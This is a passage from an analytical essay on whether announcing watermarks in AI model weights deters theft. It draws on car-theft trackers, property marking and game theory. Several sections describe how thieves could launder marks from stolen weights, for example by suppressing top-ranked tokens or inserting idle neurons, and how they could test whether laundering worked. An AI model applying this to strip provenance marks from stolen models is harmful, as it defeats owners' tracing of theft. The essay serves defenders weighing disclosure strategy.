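Another reply, *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), concerns the risk that technology will spread. That risk matters less for marks than for weapons, because a rival developer who copies the idea and marks its own models does the owner no harm.

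### Brandishing a capability

Hacking tools resemble marks more than submarines do, because hacking tools and marks are both software and can fail for reasons their owner did not foresee. Libicki (2013) argues in *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, a RAND report, that deterrence requires others to have a good idea of the possible reprisals, but that cyberattack capabilities are hard to demonstrate. Libicki concludes that showing them off "is no panacea and could even backfire".

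Harris, summarising the report for a security-industry news site, says brandishing means declaring a capability, suggesting when its owner might use it, and indicating that it would hurt. Announcing that models carry marks only declares the capability. The owner still has to make clear that it looks for stolen copies and will act against whoever holds them. In the formula for deterrence, the announcement raises m but doesn't change c, a or L. Libicki likewise warns that brandishing is unlikely to make deterrence work if the state lacks the will to act or cannot tell who attacked it.

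For Libicki, the most obvious way to demonstrate a cyberattack capability is to break into an adversary's system and leave a calling card, but getting in doesn't prove that the intruder could make the system fail. Similarly, an owner who publicly identifies a leaked copy shows only that the mark works on that copy, which the leaker may never have laundered. A thief who plans to launder a stolen copy therefore learns little about whether its mark would survive.

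In a later article, *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, Libicki (2018) argues that people inclined to attack are usually optimistic about their chances. If two threatened punishments have the same expected size, the more predictable one should therefore deter them more, because an optimist can assume that the uncertain one will fail. Marks that are announced but not described are uncertain by design, so by this argument the thieves most tempted to steal are also the most likely to dismiss the announcement. Libicki is reasoning about national leaders and does not test the argument, but it seems at least as plausible for a criminal group.

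### LoJack and the hidden tracker

The best measurements of protection that is announced but hidden come from car theft. LoJack is a small radio transmitter that an installer hides in one of many places in a car. If the owner reports the car stolen, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. Thieves could know that LoJack operated in a city, but they couldn't tell from the outside whether a particular car had it.

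Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities From Unobservable Victim Precaution*, measured how car theft changed as LoJack spread. According to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, they followed 57 American cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, using data on local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population. LoJack arrived in different cities at different times, beginning with Massachusetts in 1986, so they could compare cities that had it with cities that did not yet have it.

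They found a sharp fall in car theft in central cities, a smaller one in the rest of the state, and little change in other crimes. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, puts the effect at one fewer theft a year for every three LoJacks in central cities. Car theft had fallen by 50% in Boston since LoJack's arrival, by 35% in Newark, and by almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Crime was also changing quickly for other reasons, so the estimate per LoJack is a better guide than these raw declines.

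The effect is surprising because so few cars had the device, only about 2% even five years after LoJack entered a market. The slides explain it with a professional who steals 50 cars a year in a city where 3% of cars have LoJack. The chance of taking at least one of them is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78.

For a thief who takes 100 cars, it is about 0.95. One tracked car can also expose a whole operation. NBER reports that LoJack led to the break-up of 53 "chop shops", where thieves dismantle cars for parts, in Los Angeles alone. A small risk per car therefore added up over a thief's career. Because thieves couldn't tell which cars had LoJack, owners without it benefited too, and those who paid for the device received less than 10% of its total benefit.

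Ayres (2007), *Freakonomics of Car Theft*, suggests that LoJack also stops many owners who know about it from arranging fake thefts for the insurance money. During a night with the police in New Haven, Ayres watched them trace a "stolen" car to the cousin of its owner, who had bought the car used and arranged the theft without knowing about its LoJack. If owners who do know are deterred, part of LoJack's effect is on people who are certain that the device is there. Their position resembles that of a licensee whose contract says that its copy carries a mark.

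### When thieves know which cars to avoid

In Mexico, by contrast, Ford had LoJack installed free of charge in certain new models in four states, and its dealers publicised which models had it. The transmitter was still hidden in the car, but a thief could recognise a protected model at a glance.

*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004, grouped by state, model, model year and year of theft. The study compared each group's theft risk before and after LoJack arrived, allowing for trends within each state. Theft of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 cars a year. The records include cars that the police recovered, so the fall reflects fewer thefts rather than more recoveries.

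Some of that theft moved to states without LoJack, where the same Ford models became 52% more likely to be stolen. This cancelled about 18% of the reduction. In the nearest of those states, the risk rose by 156%. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other models, perhaps because thieves were supplying parts for particular models. In the United States, by contrast, nobody could tell which cars had LoJack, and the device also protected cars without it.

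The Mexican data also cover a period when only some of the cars were protected. After a year, owners had to pay about $100 to keep the recovery service, and only 60% did. Thieves couldn't see who had paid. The reduction in theft was 51% in the first year of a car's life and 44% in the second, so the reduction shrank much less than the coverage. Gonzalez-Navarro acknowledges that thieves may not have known the service could lapse.

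For a model owner, the main lesson of the Mexican result is that announcements can be too specific. If a developer says it marks its newest model, a thief may steal last year's model or another developer's instead. The owner might not mind the theft of a competitor's model, but it should matter to anyone concerned with theft across the industry.

### Stickers on the window

LoJack worked, so the car studies can't separate belief in the device from experience of it. *Property Marking* (Laycock, 1985) comes closer. In November 1983, police in three neighbouring Welsh villages encouraged residents to mark their televisions and other goods with their postcode and display a sticker saying so. Officers called at homes throughout the area, gave out free pens and stickers, and came back a week later. Of 2,234 households, 72% displayed a sticker.

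Reported burglaries fell from 128 in the year before the launch to 74 in the year after. All of the fall was among households that displayed stickers:

| Households | Burglaries in the year before | Burglaries in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| With stickers | 91 | 35 |
| Without stickers | 37 | 39 |

The marks themselves seem to have had very little effect. The police returned no goods because of them, and Laycock found no sign that they helped to catch anyone. Among the goods stolen from participating homes, residents had reported marking only two televisions and two hi-fi units. Burglaries of participating homes fell by about 55, but on Laycock's breakdown by type, only about 20 of these involved goods suitable for marking. The largest drop was in thefts of coins from prepayment gas and electricity meters, which nobody had marked. Laycock thought that in the area with the most burglaries,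 any "burglar beware" label might have worked as well if burglars believed it.

There are other explanations for part of the fall. Many of the reported meter burglaries were probably thefts by the householders themselves, who may have felt unable to report a burglary after joining a scheme to prevent them. Households also chose whether to take part, so those with stickers may have been more careful in other ways. And the villages lay in a fairly isolated valley where the police called at almost every door, so they almost certainly visited the burglars too, and few announcements reach their audience so directly. In earlier schemes that Laycock reviews, burglaries of participants' homes fell by 33% in Seattle and 25% in St Louis, but a Swedish scheme with less than a third of households taking part had no measurable effect.

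What happened next in Wales is better evidence for publicity. *The role of publicity in crime prevention* (Bowers and Johnson, 2003) reports that burglary rose sharply after the first year, then fell again after the scheme's early success received national coverage and a great deal of local coverage. In 1991, Laycock saw no other plausible cause for the fall. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Property Marking* describes the second-year drop as even larger than the first. The marks had not changed, so the deterrent effect apparently faded and returned with the news about them.

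Bowers and Johnson found a similar pattern in 42 English burglary schemes. On average, burglary dropped just before the schemes started work, which they attribute largely to advance publicity. They also found that changes in the amount of publicity predicted changes in burglary, after allowing for spending and for trends in the wider area. This suggests that an announcement can matter as much as the equipment, but it doesn't prove that publicity works without real measures behind it, because most of these schemes soon put such measures in place.

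### Where the comparison with car thieves fails

LoJack could work with so few transmitters because car thieves are numerous and steal repeatedly, so the risk builds up over many thefts. Someone who intends to steal one model once faces that risk only once. If 3% of copies carried marks, the thief would have a 3% chance of taking a marked one, and m could be no higher than 0.03. Even the 60% coverage in Mexico would not be enough in the running example if the thief thought each mark had a 0.7 chance of surviving, since m would then be 0.42. A model owner therefore needs to mark most copies and convince thieves that most are marked.

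Car thieves also presumably hear when the police trace a stolen car to a chop shop, which shows them that the hidden device is real without showing where it is. Weight thefts are rare and often secret, so an owner can't count on a record of arrests to support an announcement. The Welsh scheme is a closer match, because its marks led to no arrests either. But the burglars there had little at stake in any one house and could pick another, while a thief after a particular model may have no substitute.

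Detection also works differently. A car's owner notices that it is gone, and the police search for it. A developer still has the weights after someone copies them, so may not notice the theft, and has to find a suspicious model before testing it. The police can also take back a stolen car, which removes the thief's gain, while a copied file may remain in use or online even after its owner has identified it. For both reasons, a car thief who believes in LoJack has more to fear than a weight thief who believes in marks.

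The crime studies support the general idea that people respond to hidden protection they have heard about, but they don't show how large the effect would be for weights.

### What Mistral announced, and when

The January 2024 leak of a Mistral model is a case in which a company spoke publicly about a mark without describing it. Around 28 January, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on the model-sharing site HuggingFace, and someone linked to it on the message board 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that users noticed it used Mistral's prompt format and that its scores approached those of GPT-4. Some guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized", and others suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model.

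After several days of speculation, the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, attributed the leak to a customer's employee and called the model "watermarked". He disclosed nothing else about the mark, including what scheme was used or whether each customer's copy had its own mark.

Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Mistral told its early customers about the watermark before the leak, though it may have done so privately, for example in their contracts. If Mistral did tell them, the leaker either didn't get the message, didn't believe it or didn't care. Otherwise, this was silent marking, and the leak shows nothing about the effect of announcements. The public record doesn't show which of these happened.

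The statement may have mattered more for later customers. Anyone who received an early Mistral model after January 2024 had reason to think that it might carry a mark, and that Mistral could trace a leak to a particular customer with or without one. But they had also seen that Mensch did not ask HuggingFace to remove the model, and instead left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral may have acted against the customer in private. Judging by what was public, though, the expected penalty looked small, and a small L or a can cancel much of the effect of a higher m.

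The case also provides little evidence about the watermark's durability. The leaked file was in a compressed format, and another user soon released an uncompressed version. Nobody has published a test of whether the watermark survived that conversion or would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

### Does an announcement provoke laundering?

The main drawback of announcing marks is that it will lead some thieves to launder a model when they otherwise wouldn't have bothered. A customer's employee who posts a model out of enthusiasm might upload the file unaltered if nobody has mentioned marks. If the contract warns about them, the employee might spend an evening altering the file first, and the owner would lose a good chance of identifying that person.

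Suppose a mark survives with probability 0.9 if the thief does nothing and 0.7 if the thief launders without knowing the scheme. With c and a as before, the owner's chance of catching a thief and acting on it is 0.9 × 0.48, or about 0.43, if the owner stays silent, and 0.7 × 0.48, or about 0.34, after an announcement. If each theft costs the owner 100 and catching the thief recovers half of that, the announcement raises the average loss per theft from 78.4 to 83.2, so it pays if it prevents more than about 6% of thefts. If catching the thief recovers the full 100, the announcement has to prevent about 15%.

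This illustration is unfavorable to announcements because it assumes that no thief launders if the owner stays silent and that every thief does if the owner announces the marks. A state service will probably launder in either case, so an announcement does the owner little harm there. The harm comes from thieves who launder because of the announcement but still steal the weights.

Announcing a mark is harder to justify if scheme-blind removal works well. If laundering cuts the mark's chance of survival to 0.3, the announcement has to prevent about 16% of thefts to be worthwhile when the owner recovers half the loss, and about 34% when the owner recovers all of it. The announcement is also less likely to deter thieves who know the mark is weak. The owner may do better to keep quiet and hope that thieves are careless.

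A common reply is that laundering takes skill and computing time, and may damage the model. The defence analyst Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, lists a similar benefit of revealing military technology, because rivals may spend resources on countermeasures "based upon an incomplete grasp" of what they face. A thief who knows that marks exist but not which kind may likewise try several removal methods where one would have been enough, and can't be sure when to stop.

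How much this protects the owner depends on the size of those costs. In the running example, a thief who puts the chance of a mark at 0.8 expects to lose about 138 without laundering and about 108 with it, so laundering is worthwhile if the effort and lost quality come to less than about 31. Nasery and colleagues usually found that laundering reduced the model's usefulness by less than a tenth. If the thief's gain falls in proportion, that is a loss of less than 10, too little to deter laundering. Some methods described earlier, such as inserting idle neurons or wrapping each question in an extra instruction, cost even less.

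Having to launder the model can still deter some thieves by reducing their gain. If laundering takes 10 from a gain of 100, the theft is worth 90, and the belief threshold falls from about 0.52 to 0.47. A thief with an m of 0.5, who would have stolen if laundering were free, now stays away. The effect could be larger for a thief who has to combine several methods, but Nasery and colleagues knew which scheme they were attacking, so their figures don't show how much damage not knowing the scheme would add.

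An owner can make different announcements to different audiences. A warning in a licence reaches people the owner can name and sue, and a modest rise in m may be enough to deter them. A press release also reaches outside groups that the owner may never find and that may respond only by laundering. The owner could tell only licensees, through their contracts, but a contract that hundreds of customers have read will not stay private for long.

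## How a sophisticated thief discounts a claim that cannot be checked

The examples of announced marking assumed that thieves largely believe the owner. A sophisticated thief would ask whether an owner with no working marks would have made the same announcement. If so, the announcement gives the thief no reason to change plans.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability, and an employer who doesn't. Suppose Sally would be bored in an easy job if she is able and overwhelmed in a demanding one if she isn't. The employer can then believe what she says about her ability, because a lie would land her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor her work, Sally wants it whatever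 her ability. She will say she is able in either case, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

A model's owner is like the Sally who wants the better-paid job. The owner gains if thieves believe the model carries working marks, whether or not it does, and can make that claim in one sentence of a press release.

Farrell and Rabin also describe a middle case, in which Sally wants to seem somewhat better than she is, but not so good that she gets work she can't handle. Vague claims can then be informative, because the only exaggerations she could make are larger than she wants. Owners don't have this reason for restraint, since an owner whose marks have a 30% chance of surviving would usually be glad for a thief to believe the chance is 90%.

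Farrell and Rabin remark that in practice people seem to lie less, and question each other less, than game theory predicts. A careless thief may well believe an announcement, as the Welsh burglars apparently believed the stickers.

Cheap talk can sometimes deter even a calculating attacker. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) models a defender whose power to retaliate is either high or low. The defender knows which, and can claim either without penalty. The attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack. The defender then sees an unreliable sign of whether an attack occurred, and decides whether to retaliate.

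Defenders in this model can't always tell the truth, because if attackers trusted their claims, a weak defender would gain by claiming to be strong. Attackers ignoring the claims entirely is always a stable outcome. Under certain conditions there is a second stable outcome, in which strong defenders always claim to be strong, weak ones do so only some of the time, and attacks are less frequent than when attackers ignore the claims.

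That result depends on behaviour that doesn't fit marks very well. Weak defenders must sometimes be willing to admit weakness, and they are willing because, in this outcome, claiming strength brings more attacks than admitting weakness. A defender who has claimed strength retaliates whatever the evidence shows, so an attacker gains little by holding back. But the owner of a model can't punish companies whose models show no match, and has no obvious reason to admit that its marks don't work.

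### What the claim does to the thief's estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim | surviving mark) / P(claim | no surviving mark).

The fraction on the right, called the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the claim is in the two cases.

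Suppose a thief starts with an m of 0.3, made up of a 0.6 chance that the copy has a mark and a 0.5 chance that the mark survives laundering. The odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. If nine owners in ten would announce marks whether or not they had any that survive, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. The thief therefore stays at 0.3, well below the threshold of about 0.52. (These figures are illustrative, as before.)

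The threshold odds are about 1.09 and the thief's prior odds are 0.43, so the thief needs evidence about 2.5 times (1.09 / 0.43) as likely to come from an owner with surviving marks as from one without. If every owner with surviving marks made an announcement, it would be strong enough evidence only if no more than about 39% of the other owners made it too. It is hard to see why the remaining 61% would stay silent when making the announcement has no downside for them.

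Announced marking looked more effective in the earlier example because it raised the thief's estimate that a mark exists from 0.3 to 0.8. To justify that increase, the thief would have to think the announcement more than nine times as likely if a mark exists as if none does.

Evidence that a mark exists may not be enough either. If this thief became certain that the copy was marked but learned nothing about durability, m would rise only to 0.5. The owner usually knows whether it put marks in a model, but it can only predict whether they will survive removal methods it hasn't seen. Even if the owner is known to be honest, its claim that the marks will survive is therefore only an opinion.

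An announcement could even lower m. As the last section explained, announcing marks leads some thieves to launder models they would otherwise have left alone, which harms only owners with real marks to lose. If that led only 60% of owners with surviving marks to announce them, while 90% of the others claimed to have some, the likelihood ratio would be two-thirds and an announcement would lower m from 0.3 to about 0.22. This may not happen, because owners with good marks also have more reason to expect deterrence to work once someone tests the claim.

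Several weaker pieces of evidence can together be strong enough when a single claim is not. Likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces are independent, so two would be just enough if each were 1.6 times as likely when the owner has surviving marks as when it doesn't. An outside tester's report and a leak that the owner had publicly traced might qualify, but a second press release would not.

### When silence counts against the owner

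An owner could offer proof instead of a bare claim, so a thief might infer something from the lack of proof. Two papers from 1981 show when that inference is sound.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller who may keep quiet but can't lie, because buyers can check any statement at no cost. In Grossman's example, the seller has a box that could hold 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, rational buyers conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", they conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst that fits what they have heard, so the seller does best to disclose everything.

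Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes any missing fact is very unfavourable. The result holds only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

In a variation, the buyer has time to take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Likewise, if an owner publishes three results from its durability tests, a thief should assume that the unpublished ones were no better than the weakest of the three. If an owner follows Holmes's suggestion and says which alterations its marks survive, but mentions fine-tuning and leaves out pruning, a thief will probably try pruning.

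In its strongest form, the argument implies that a thief would dismiss any claim the owner doesn't prove. If proof had no drawbacks for owners, every owner with surviving marks would provide it. Only owners without surviving marks would offer no proof, so the thief's m would fall from 0.3 to zero.

But proof usually has a cost. As Richarson (2001) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure*, the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the higher the fixed cost of disclosing, the better the news must be before anyone discloses it. Those who stay silent therefore include some with fairly good news.

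A simple case shows how this works. Let quality q be spread evenly between 0 and 1, let buyers pay whatever quality they expect, and let proof cost k. A seller who proves quality q ends up with q − k. If every seller below some level t stays silent, buyers pay silent sellers the average of that group, t/2. The seller exactly at t is indifferent between the two, so

t − k = t/2, which gives t = 2k.

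With k = 0, every seller proves their quality, as in Grossman's argument. With k = 0.1, the bottom fifth of sellers by quality stay silent. With k = 0.5, no seller proves anything, and buyers expect a silent seller to have average quality.

The owner of a marked model who proves the mark exists mainly risks giving away the secret, since a demonstration that convinces a thief may also show what to remove. Armed forces stay silent about some weapons for the same reason. War on the Rocks quotes Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." The Pentagon's refusal to demonstrate a weapon is therefore not good evidence that it lacks the weapon.

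Suppose only a tenth of owners with surviving marks would accept this loss to prove them. Silence is then 0.9 times as likely from those owners as from the rest, and it lowers m from 0.3 to about 0.28. Refusing to prove the marks is therefore weak evidence that they don't work. Saying that they are too secret to demonstrate isn't evidence that they do work, because an owner with no marks could say the same.

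An owner may also be silent because it has never hired anyone to attack its marks and so doesn't know how well they resist removal. A thief can't tell that owner from one whose tests went badly.

This leniency depends on owners being unable to prove that their marks survive without giving up the secret. If they could, and half of those with surviving marks did, an owner's silence would lower m to about 0.18. Richarson also cites a later result by Verrecchia that withholding information does more damage when the information is more precise. Silence would therefore hurt an owner that could measure durability exactly more than one that could offer only a rough demonstration.

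Grossman's other remedy, for sellers who can't prove quality at all, is a warranty against a visible failure, such as a car breaking down. A warranty doesn't help here, because a thief will not ask for compensation if a mark fails.

### What a thief can find out independently

A capable thief can consult evidence other than the owner's statements. The easiest to obtain is published durability results, which are mixed. Nasery and colleagues defeated most of the schemes they attacked, while *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports a mark that survived every test its designers ran, including rewording of the model's answers. A thief can use such results to estimate how often marks survive in general, but not to learn which scheme a silent owner chose.

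The developer's staff can reveal much more, since an employee may know whether marks exist, how they work and how they performed in internal tests. Suppose a thief recruits an informant who gives the right answer nine times in ten. m rises from 0.3 to about 0.79 if the informant says the marks will survive, and falls to about 0.05 if the informant says they won't. Either answer changes the thief's estimate much more than a press release would. The thief must still consider the informant's motives, since someone selling access to the weights has a strong incentive to say they are unmarked.

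A thief who can copy weights from a developer's network may be able to copy the marking code too. The code would reveal the scheme, and if the keys were stored with it, the thief would have a working detector. Finding no code is also evidence that there are no surviving marks. Suppose a search would find no code 40% of the time when the owner has surviving marks and 80% of the time otherwise. The second figure is below 100% because some owners without surviving marks still have code for weak ones. An unsuccessful search then lowers m, the thief's estimate of the probability that the owner has surviving marks, to about 0.18.

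| What the thief learns, starting from m = 0.3 | Likelihood ratio | m afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The owner announces marks, as most owners would | 1 | 0.30 |
| The owner declines to prove them, as nine in ten with surviving marks would | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| A search of the owner's network finds no marking code | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| A 90% reliable informant reports that they will survive | 9 | 0.79 |
| A 90% reliable informant reports that they won't | 0.11 | 0.05 |

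A thief who has copies supplied to two different customers can compare them, with little effort, to test the claim that each copy carries its own mark. If the files are identical, the claim is false, though both may still share a mark that identifies the model but not the customer. If the files differ, the thief knows where to look for the marks, though the differences may have another cause, such as a later round of training. The comparison doesn't reveal any parts of the marks that are the same in both copies.

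Finally, a thief can practise by marking a freely available model with several published schemes, trying to remove the marks with general-purpose methods, and checking which survive. The thief chose the keys for these practice copies and so has the detectors needed to check them. The results don't show whether the stolen model is clean, but they help the thief estimate how likely a mark is to survive. If practice lowered that estimate from 0.5 to 0.2, m would fall from 0.3 to 0.12.

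The thief's estimate becomes less reliable the more the practice schemes differ from the real one. If the owner uses an unpublished scheme that works on a different principle, the thief's overconfidence would make the stolen copy easier to find, but it would also keep the fingerprint from deterring the theft.

### The four thieves weigh the claim

A licensee has some reason to believe the owner. A statement in a contract is more credible than one in a press release, because customers who discover that it was false may leave or sue. Two licensees who trust each other can compare their files, but each then depends on the other to keep quiet. Many licensees have so much to lose that it hardly matters whether they believe the owner. If L is 800 instead of 400, the threshold falls to about 0.26, and a licensee who starts at 0.3 stays honest even if they give the announcement no weight.

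Insiders don't need to rely on the owner's announcement. The engineer who built the scheme has probably seen it fail, and other employees can ask colleagues, whose answers they will usually trust more than the company's public position. An owner with no fingerprints can't expect to hide that from its staff for long. If the fingerprints are good, they deter some theft by insiders with no extra effort from the owner. The difficulty arises when an insider talks to an outsider.

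A criminal group has the least evidence for judging the claim. It can read the published research and run practice trials, but it probably can't compare copies of the weights or search the developer's network at leisure. If it thinks clearly, it keeps its estimate close to 0.3 after an announcement and steals the weights.

However, a group that plans to sell the weights also has a credibility problem. Its buyers can't check whether the copy is clean, and any seller could claim to have removed the marks. If buyers' doubts reduce the group's gain from 100 to below about 58, the group prefers not to steal even when m is 0.3. An announcement that fails to convince a skilled thief might still lower the price that less skilled customers will pay. Nobody seems to have tested this.

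A state service may have access to every kind of evidence just described, and time to collect it before copying anything. Its m will depend mainly on what it finds. It will probably learn if the marks are poor. If they are good and the keys are well protected, the evidence may convince it more than any public statement could that the marks work, though that may not deter it.

Some recent evidence suggests that well-funded copiers look for defences. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued the warning mentioned earlier about six Chinese companies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). The tactics it lists include "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures" and automatically switching to another route when a developer blocks one.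 PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy had called a similar White House accusation "pure slander".

The advisory concerns distillation, not stolen weights, so it isn't evidence that anyone searches weights for marks. It tells developers to watch for suspicious use, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, to make copying less useful. A copier might detect altered answers by measuring their quality, but the same tests would probably miss a well-made mark, which leaves quality almost unchanged. The advisory supports a narrower point, that some copiers check for a developer's defences instead of trusting its claims about them. Thieves with similar resources could be expected to treat claims about marks the same way.

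### The thief can't check the result either

A thief can discount the owner's claims and look for better evidence. But a thief who lacks the owner's detector has a serious problem, because they cannot tell when the laundering has worked.

Nasery and colleagues didn't have this difficulty, because they could test each altered model with the owner's secret queries. Real thieves don't have those queries, so they can't check in the same way whether an attack has worked. One of the attacks, SuppressTop-k, discards the k words or word-pieces that the model ranks highest at each of the first n steps of an answer and picks from the rest. Asked for the capital of France, a model might rank "Paris" first, "paris" second and "The" third. With k = 2, the answer no longer begins with "Paris", and an owner who checks only the beginning finds no match.

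An answer that starts with "The" may go on to say "capital of France is Paris", so an owner who searches the whole reply for "Paris" will still find it. The thief could discard more words (k) for longer (n), but paying customers would then get worse answers. The researchers had the queries and could see how much discarding was enough, whereas a thief has to choose k and n without knowing the triggers or how the owner compares the replies.

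Successful removal of one mark also says nothing about a second. Suppose an owner who marks its models uses several marks, and each has an independent 0.5 chance of surviving. With n marks, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. Since the thief puts the chance that the copy is marked at all at 0.6,

m = 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ).

That is 0.30 for one mark, 0.45 for two and 0.525 for three, which is just over the threshold. The owner doesn't need to prove that there are three marks, as long as the thief would naturally assume it. Marks of the same family would tend to fail together, so m would rise more slowly with each added mark.

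A thief who makes a stolen model public has to worry about future detection methods as well as current ones, even if the fingerprint seems to have been removed or hidden. The file keeps whatever it contains, and the owner can test it again years later with a better detector. For example, the method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2026 could expose a thief who had used idle neurons to hide an image model's marks three years earlier.

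These are strong reasons to think that a thief can't reduce m to zero, but deterrence requires m to stay above the thief's threshold. Practice runs can give a thief good reason to think removal is likely, even without a way to confirm it. If they lower the thief's estimate of each mark's chance of survival to 0.2, m is only about 0.29, even assuming three independent marks. That is too low to deter the ordinary thief in the running example, though it would deter a licensee with a threshold of 0.26. Lingering doubt therefore works best on people with a lot to lose, who were already the easiest to deter.

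A claim that cannot be checked is much less of a deterrent to a thief who can keep the model private. If the chance of a check falls to 0.05, as in the earlier example of a state service, even certainty that a mark survives doesn't deter the theft, so the thief has little reason to confirm that the mark is gone. Private use may bring in less than selling a public service, but with an m of 0.3 the gain would have to fall below about 5 for the theft to stop being worthwhile. Doubt about the mark may still persuade someone who has already taken the weights not to offer them publicly, which limits the damage but doesn't prevent the theft.

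A thief who can bear exposure doesn't much need certainty either. With c and a as before, the expected loss is at most 0.48 × L. If L, the thief's loss from being identified, is less than about 208, the expected loss is below the gain of 100 even when m is 1. This could easily be true of a government that expects to deny the accusation and whose courts won't enforce a foreign judgment, but it probably isn't true of a company with customers and offices in the owner's country.

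The argument fails most directly against a thief who has obtained the detector. That thief can launder the weights, test them and launder them again until the mark no longer shows, as the researchers did. The thief may still doubt that the detector covers every mark. An owner can preserve that doubt by using different kinds of marks and keeping their keys in separate places under different people's control, so that one break-in or one recruited employee doesn't expose them all. A thief with a clean result from one detector would then be deterred only if they put the chance that another mark survives above 0.52.

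## Deliberate ambiguity about whether and which copies are marked

An owner can also be deliberately ambiguous, leaving thieves unsure whether any copies are marked, or which ones. For example, a developer might tell customers that "some copies of our models may carry identifying marks."

Under secrecy, the owner says nothing, and a thief may never wonder whether a copy is marked. An owner who says that every copy is marked, but not how, leaves only the method uncertain. An owner who claims marks that don't exist is bluffing. Ambiguity can be close to bluffing, because "may carry marks" is literally true even when no copy has one.

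### Known and unknown odds

If an owner says only that some copies are marked, rather than half, a thief doesn't know the odds of stealing a marked one. Barnum and Nagin (2021), in *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, explain the difference with two urns, following the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and a player wins $50 by drawing red and loses $40 by drawing blue. The other offers the same bet but holds 100 red and blue balls in an unknown mixture, with every mixture equally likely. Both bets are worth $5 on average, yet most people prefer the urn with the known mixture, even if they have to pay to choose it. If thieves share this preference, called ambiguity aversion, an owner can deter some of them by withholding the odds. Hidden car trackers worked under similar conditions, since thieves knew that some cars had them but not how many.

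A thief who compares only average gains and losses would treat the two statements alike. Suppose a mark survives laundering with probability 0.8. If half of all copies are marked, m is 0.4. If the thief thinks any coverage from none to all is equally likely, the average coverage is also half, so m is the same. Since 0.4 is below the running example's threshold of about 0.52, the thief steals in both cases.

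Ambiguity helps the owner only if the thief dwells on the bad possibilities. In a simple model, the thief puts weight w on the worst case, in which every copy is marked and m is 0.8, and the remaining weight on the best case, in which m is zero. The thief then acts as if m were 0.8w, so ambiguity deters only a fairly pessimistic thief, one whose w is above about 0.65.

### How many copies the owner has to mark

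If the owner marks a share q of copies, the thief can't tell which, and a mark survives with probability s, then m = q × s. To reach the threshold, the owner needs

q ≥ 0.52 / s.

With s = 0.8, q has to be about 0.65, so the owner could leave roughly a third of the copies unmarked. With s = 0.6, q has to be about 0.87. With s = 0.5, even marking every copy isn't enough. A licensee with twice as much to lose, whose threshold is about 0.26, would be deterred at s = 0.8 if only a third of copies were marked. (All these figures are illustrative.)

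Marking every copy is usually better if marking takes few resources, as with Brown and colleagues' mark. In the example, raising coverage from 65% to 100% raises the thief's expected loss from about 100 to about 154. At 65% the owner has no safety margin, so the theft goes ahead if the thief values the model slightly more or is slightly less convinced that the marks work.

Partial coverage also creates two problems that full coverage avoids. First, the owner has to keep secret which copies are marked. The 0.65 figure assumes that thieves can't tell marked copies from unmarked ones, so it no longer holds if a thief knows that the unmarked copies are the older ones, or is an insider who can look up which copies are unmarked. Second, when someone does steal an unmarked copy, the owner has nothing to trace it by.

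An owner might still reasonably mark only some copies. It cannot mark copies that customers received before marking began. If marking requires further training, the owner may have to test each copy again, and a hospital that has already validated a model may refuse any change to it. An owner might also keep its best scheme for the copies most at risk, so that fewer people can study it.

An owner has to decide whether to publish the share of copies that are marked. If 80% are marked and thieves would otherwise guess 50%, publishing the figure would raise m from 0.4 to 0.64, provided thieves believed it. If only 30% are marked, the owner does better to let them guess. But thieves may realize this and take "some copies" to mean "not many", just as Grossman's buyers assumed the worst about a silent seller. Silence is weaker evidence of low coverage here, because outsiders can't check the figure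 and an owner with high coverage therefore gains less by publishing it.

### Strategic ambiguity about weapons

States have used this kind of ambiguity for decades. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) starts from two examples. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, which may deter enemies without inviting sanctions or an arms race. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by the late 1990s, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies. The United States and its allies still invaded in 2003. States with and without such weapons can adopt the same policy for different reasons.

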